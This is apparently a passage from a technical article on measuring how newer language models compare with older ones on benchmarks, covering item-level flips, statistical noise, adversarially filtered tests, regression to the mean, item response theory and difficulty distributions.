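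Comparing models at their best requires equal effort to find the best settings for each. If a developer tries fifty configurations for its new model and one for the old, some of the difference between their scores comes from the extra tuning. Evaluators should choose settings on separate practice tasks, with the same number of trials for each model, and use those settings for both the original and the shifted test. When resources allow, running both models at several budgets shows whether the gap narrows at all of them or only under a tight limit.

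## Is the newer model failing the same questions as the older one?

When two models take the same test under the same conditions, the newer one can have a smaller generalization gap and still fail questions that the older one got right. The gap compares averages, so it can't reveal these losses. Evaluators can find them by sorting the questions into a two-by-two table of whether each model passed or failed. For example, if failures on a shifted test of 100 questions fall from 30 to 20, the newer model may have corrected 10 of the old failures and added none, or corrected 25 and added 15.

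| | Newer model right | Newer model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older model right | 65 | 5 |
| Older model wrong | 15 | 15 |

The five questions that only the older model got right are negative flips, and the 15 that only the newer model got right are positive flips. The negative flip rate is the share of questions the older model got right that the newer model gets wrong, here 5 of 70, or 7%. The 15 questions that both models got wrong are persistent errors.

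A test score changes by the number of positive flips minus the number of negative ones. With all counts as percentages of the questions,

fall in the gap = (positive − negative flips on the shifted test) − (positive − negative flips on the original test)

The newer model scores 10 points higher than the older one on the shifted test. If the score on the original test rose by 3 points, the gap shrank by 7. The gap would shrink by the same amount whether the newer model fixed 10 of the older model's 30 failures and made no new ones, or fixed all 30 and made 20 new ones. The second upgrade would be much more disruptive for someone who relies on the older model's right answers.

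If the two models' failures were unrelated, they would share only about 6 questions (30% of 20), but they share 15. The newer model could have inherited a weakness, or the shared questions could be hard for most models. Comparing the older model with a third model from another developer that also fails 20 questions can help distinguish these explanations. If those two share about 15 failures, the questions are probably hard for most models. If they share only 8, the two generations may have a weakness in common, perhaps from similar training data.

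### Are the flips real?

McNemar's test (1947) checks whether two models that answered the same questions differ in accuracy. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that only the questions on which the models disagree matter. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. In the example, the 20 disagreements split 15 to 5 in the newer model's favour. Twenty coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time, so the newer model is probably better on the shifted test. McNemar's test doesn't measure the gap, which also depends on the original test, and it can't identify which of the five negative flips are real.

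Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions with the same settings, and 1.3% of the results changed between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the software that ran the model raised this to as much as 2.8%. They also tested versions that store numbers less precisely to save computation, and two of these each changed about 9% of the results. One changed about 1,100 in each direction and was as accurate as the original. The other lost about 1,240 right answers and gained about 1,040, and the test identified it as worse. The two versions changed nearly the same number of results, so only the balance of losses and gains showed which one had lost accuracy.

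Noise is larger when a model chooses its words at random. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, and we run it twice. It gets about 70 right in the first run and fails about 21 of those in the second, so the negative flip rate is 30% even though the model hasn't changed. The expected share of all questions that flip from right to wrong between two runs of the same model is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a right answer to each question. If 20 of the 100 questions in the first example were coin tosses for both models, chance alone would produce about five negative flips.

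A single run can also miss real losses. If a model's chance of answering a question correctly falls from 90% to 60%, it will still usually get the question right. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore ran each of 900 questions 50 times on each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. As a check, they shuffled the model labels on the answers 1,000 times, and the procedure found no reliable changes in the shuffled data.

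| Upgrade | Test | Change in score (points) | Questions reliably better (%) | Questions reliably worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad maths | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad maths | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
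| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Every upgrade made the model reliably worse on some questions, even when the average score rose. The share of questions with losses is probably higher here than on most tests, because the researchers picked benchmarks on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong. Some of the losses come from formatting. On the instruction-following test, Sol's 3.9-point drop shrinks to 0.04 points if the grader ignores small differences in layout.

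Xu and Wu then imitated an ordinary evaluation by picking one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model. Across the two upgrades in the table and the direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol, this produced 175 negative flips, close to the total of 202 reliable losses. But only 87 of the flips, about half, were on questions where the newer model was reliably worse, and eight were on questions where it was reliably better. The single answers missed the other 115 reliable losses.

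Ten runs per question may not be enough. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each and compared the results with single answers at temperature zero. The single answers changed on 329 questions, and the ten-run method did not confirm 83 of these changes. It also found 179 changes that the single answers missed. But Cacioli used the same threshold, a difference of about 17 points, for every question. If both models have a 50% chance on a question, about half the time their scores out of ten will differ by two or more, which is enough to pass the threshold. Some of the confirmed changes may therefore be noise too.

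### Flips and drift in open models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips for six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy rose on all six of their tests, but each test also had negative flips, questions that Qwen2.5 answered correctly and Qwen3 did not. Of the questions Qwen2.5 had solved, Qwen3 failed 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) on GSM8K; 15 of 125 (12%) on HumanEval, a programming test; 365 of 1,245 (29%) on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question; and 61 of 147 (41%) on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

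Lucky guesses explain much of the GPQA figure. Qwen2.5's score on that test matches what we would expect from a model that knows about a tenth of the answers and guesses the rest among four options. A second model that knew the same answers and guessed the rest independently would get about half of the 147 wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the same calculation gives a rate of about 14%, half the observed rate. Sheng and Lu ran each model only once per question, so some of the remaining flips are probably noise too.

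The researchers mainly aimed to predict flips from signals available when a model answers. The newer model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier maths, while comparing the probabilities the two models gave to the same text helped more on harder maths and code. No signal worked best everywhere, so no single one can yet replace testing item by item.

Researchers who keep only total scores can measure how far scores drift between generations, but not how many individual questions flip between right and wrong. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations from each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They gave each model 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, using three prompts per question, for about 36,000 individual results. Scores moved by 8.0 points on average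 between adjacent generations, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation with no real change, and 47.5% of the changes were drops. The simulation treats every result as independent, which is only roughly true, and four of the five tests are modified versions of the published ones.

Fan and colleagues did not save the result for each question, but the overall scores limit how many answers could have changed from right to wrong. On the truthfulness test, Qwen2 scored 51.3% and Qwen2.5 scored 24.7%, so Qwen2.5 must have lost at least 52% of Qwen2's right answers (the negative flip rate). Mistral's second and third generations scored nearly the same, 51.2% and 50.0%, but their negative flip rate could be anywhere from 2% to 98%.

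### Tests built from an old model's mistakes

Some test makers run a model on many candidate questions and keep only those it gets wrong. This is called adversarial filtering. To build ImageNet-A, researchers downloaded many labelled photos and kept the ones that a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassified. By design, that model scores about 0% on the test, so its gap is as large as it can be. Almost any other model of similar accuracy will do better, because it makes somewhat different mistakes.

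*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* shows how filtering questions by one model's failures affects a trend. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the original test score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A, which has 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, the curve bends sharply upwards, and each extra point on the original test brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, compared with about 1.1 on ImageNet's fresh replica. A model 4 points better than ResNet-50 on the original test would therefore have an ImageNet-A gap at least 28 points smaller. The bend occurs at the accuracy of the model that ImageNet-A's makers happened to use as a filter, so it is weak evidence of when classifiers in general became better at recognising unusual photos.

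Something similar happened with SWAG, a test of common sense for language models. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, Google's BERT scored 86%. The filtering had made the test hard mainly for the kind of model that existed at the time.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between models that weren't used to filter the test. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used models of different strengths to filter several language tests. Stronger filters lowered every model's score. On two of the tests, the strongest filters left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%, so close that a few questions could change the ranking.

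One safeguard is to include unfiltered questions and report their scores separately. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, has 437 questions filtered against GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered ones. If a newer model gains 30 points on the filtered questions and 10 on the unfiltered ones, much of the larger gain may come from the filter having targeted a different model. The comparison isn't perfect, because the filtered questions may also be harder in general. A fresh replica can't always repeat the filtering. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) made new questions only for the unfiltered part, because the GPT-3 model used for filtering was no longer available.

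When a test maker uses several models to filter a test, evaluators can compare the scores of models related to them with the scores of unrelated models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compares 15 models from the families used in its filtering with three models that had no connection to it. A difference between the groups can come from the filter or from real differences in ability, so this comparison can suggest that the filter affected the scores but can't prove it.

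### Why old failures look fixed

A set of past failures will usually shrink on a second attempt, even if the model hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. (Software engineers use "regression" differently, to mean a decline after an update, which *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes.) Suppose a model has a 70% chance of passing each of 100 questions. It fails about 30 of them in one run. If it tries those 30 again, it will pass about 21. Someone who saved the 30 failures as a "hard" test would see the score rise from 0% to about 70% with no improvement in the model.

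The jump is smaller if the model fails some questions consistently. Suppose it always fails 20 of the 100 questions and has an 87.5% chance of passing each of the other 80. It still scores about 70%, but on a second attempt it passes only about 9 of the 30 or so questions it failed, or 29%.

Rerunning the older model on the questions it failed shows how many it gets right just by trying again. If it now scores 29% and the newer model scores 50%, the newer model's real advantage is 21 points, not 50. A classifier like ResNet-50 gives the same answers every time, so the fair baseline is a second network trained by the same recipe from a different random start.

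The effect reverses on questions that the older model got right. Cacioli found that among the questions Llama 3 answered correctly at least eight times out of ten, 105 got reliably worse in Llama 3.1 and none got reliably better. Among those it answered correctly at most two times out of ten, 163 got better and none got worse. Cacioli attributes part of this pattern to regression to the mean, which can cause the same error with the problems in the section on trends, since they were chosen because small models beat large ones on them.

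### Separating hard questions from weak models

Failure rates mix the difficulty of a question with the ability of the models that tried it. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates both. In its simplest version, each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty *d*, and

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *d*))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. If half of a group of weak models with an ability of −1 fail one question, and half of a group of strong models with an ability of 2 fail another, the failure rates are equal but the difficulties are −1 and 2. This matters for gaps because people often test older models on older questions and newer models on newer ones. Models that took both tests link the two scales. A fitting procedure then finds the abilities and difficulties that make the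 observed results most likely.

The formula also predicts how a gap changes when only a model's general ability improves. Suppose the original questions have a difficulty of 0 and the shifted ones a difficulty of 2. A model with an ability of 1 scores 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. Its successor, with an ability of 2, scores 88% and 50%, a gap of 38 points. The gap fell by 8 points without any progress specific to the shifted questions, and on the logit scale the gap is 2 for both models. The successor would have to score above its predicted 50% on the shifted test to show progress beyond its general ability, which is the same idea as effective robustness.

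The simple version gives each model a single ability, so a more able model must have a better chance on every question. Negative flips, where the newer model misses a question the older one got right, should then happen only by chance. Xu and Wu found real ones in every comparison, so evaluators should still look at individual questions.

### How the mix of difficulty changes a gap

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a test as a set of questions distributed along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. A score is an average over that distribution, so two tests of the same skill can give different comparisons of the same two models. Suppose an older model scores 90% on the original test and a newer one 92%. On easy shifted questions they score 80% and 82%, so the gap stays at 10 points. On hard ones they score 30% and 60%, so the gap shrinks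 from 60 points to 32.

| Shifted test | Older model: *b*, gap | Newer model: *b*, gap | Fall in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 70.0%, 20.0 points | 77.6%, 14.4 points | 5.6 |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 40.0%, 50.0 points | 64.4%, 27.6 points | 22.4 |

The gap shrinks four times as much on the harder mix of questions, even though neither model has changed. Adversarial filtering shifts a test towards that harder mix.

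Sun and colleagues prove a limit on this distortion. If one model's lead over another changes by at most *L* points per unit of difficulty, then

difference between the leads on two tests ≤ *L* × distance between their difficulty mixes

The distance is the average amount questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other. Suppose the easy questions have a difficulty of 0.3 and the hard ones 0.7. The newer model's lead grows from 2 points on the easy questions to 30 on the hard ones, a rise of 28 points over 0.4 units of difficulty, or 70 points per unit. Turning the first mix into the second means moving 60% of the questions by 0.4, an average of 0.24. The limit is 70 × 0.24 = 16.8 points, which equals the difference between the leads of 7.6 and 24.4 points.

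Tests often have an uneven mix of difficulties. Sun and colleagues estimated question difficulties for 25 benchmarks, using results from 12 models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters for most of them. On ten benchmarks, the average question would have to move by at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to spread the questions evenly. Eight had a stretch of at least a tenth of the scale with no questions in it, where a newer model could improve without raising its score. An even spread is only a default for when nobody knows which difficulties matter. A test for a particular use should match the questions that come up in that use.

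A newer model may improve on only part of the difficulty range. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ranked the questions in six datasets by difficulty, using results from thousands of language models. Training on only easy or only hard examples did not consistently improve performance across the whole range. Evaluators should therefore fix the difficulty mix before comparing generations, or report *b* separately for easy, medium and hard questions. The models used to set the difficulty levels should not include the ones being compared, as Wu and Lo's difficulty groups show.

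### Finding a persistent core of errors

Some questions may defeat one generation after another, and these are the best guide to what a newer model still can't do. A careful search for them has several steps:

1. Choose several models from each generation, with similar sizes in both and from more than one developer. A question that only one company's models fail may reflect that company's training data.
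2. Run every model on every question several times. With a 70% chance of passing each time, a model fails about 300 of 1,000 questions in one run, but only about 27 in all of three runs and two in all of five. Vary the prompt between runs too. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that repeating a run at temperature zero changed the outcome of at most 2.7% of items, while changing the prompt moved results 11 to 58 times as much.
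3. Keep the questions that most models in both generations fail nearly every time, with a cut-off fixed in advance, such as passing fewer than one run in five.
4. Read those questions. Some will have a wrong answer key or a missing requirement. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) documents both label errors and recurring mistakes by models, such as rounding up prime numbers.
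5. Work out what the remaining questions have in common, write new ones with the same feature, and test both generations on them.

Dropping questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong over ten runs saves money in other comparisons, but it would spoil a search for persistent errors, because the questions a model always gets wrong are the ones the search is meant to find. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping both kinds because they rarely help to tell two versions of a model apart. This cut one exam nearly in half and kept 86% of the questions on which a compressed model's result differed from the original's.

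The last step needs new questions because the core consists of questions that models failed, so scores on it will tend to rise on any later attempt. Suppose most of the core involves calculations with dates. If the older models score 20% on 200 new date questions and the newer ones score 25%, the weakness largely remains, even if the newer models now pass half of the original core. If the newer models score 80%, they have learned to handle dates, and the core questions they still fail are probably hard for another reason.
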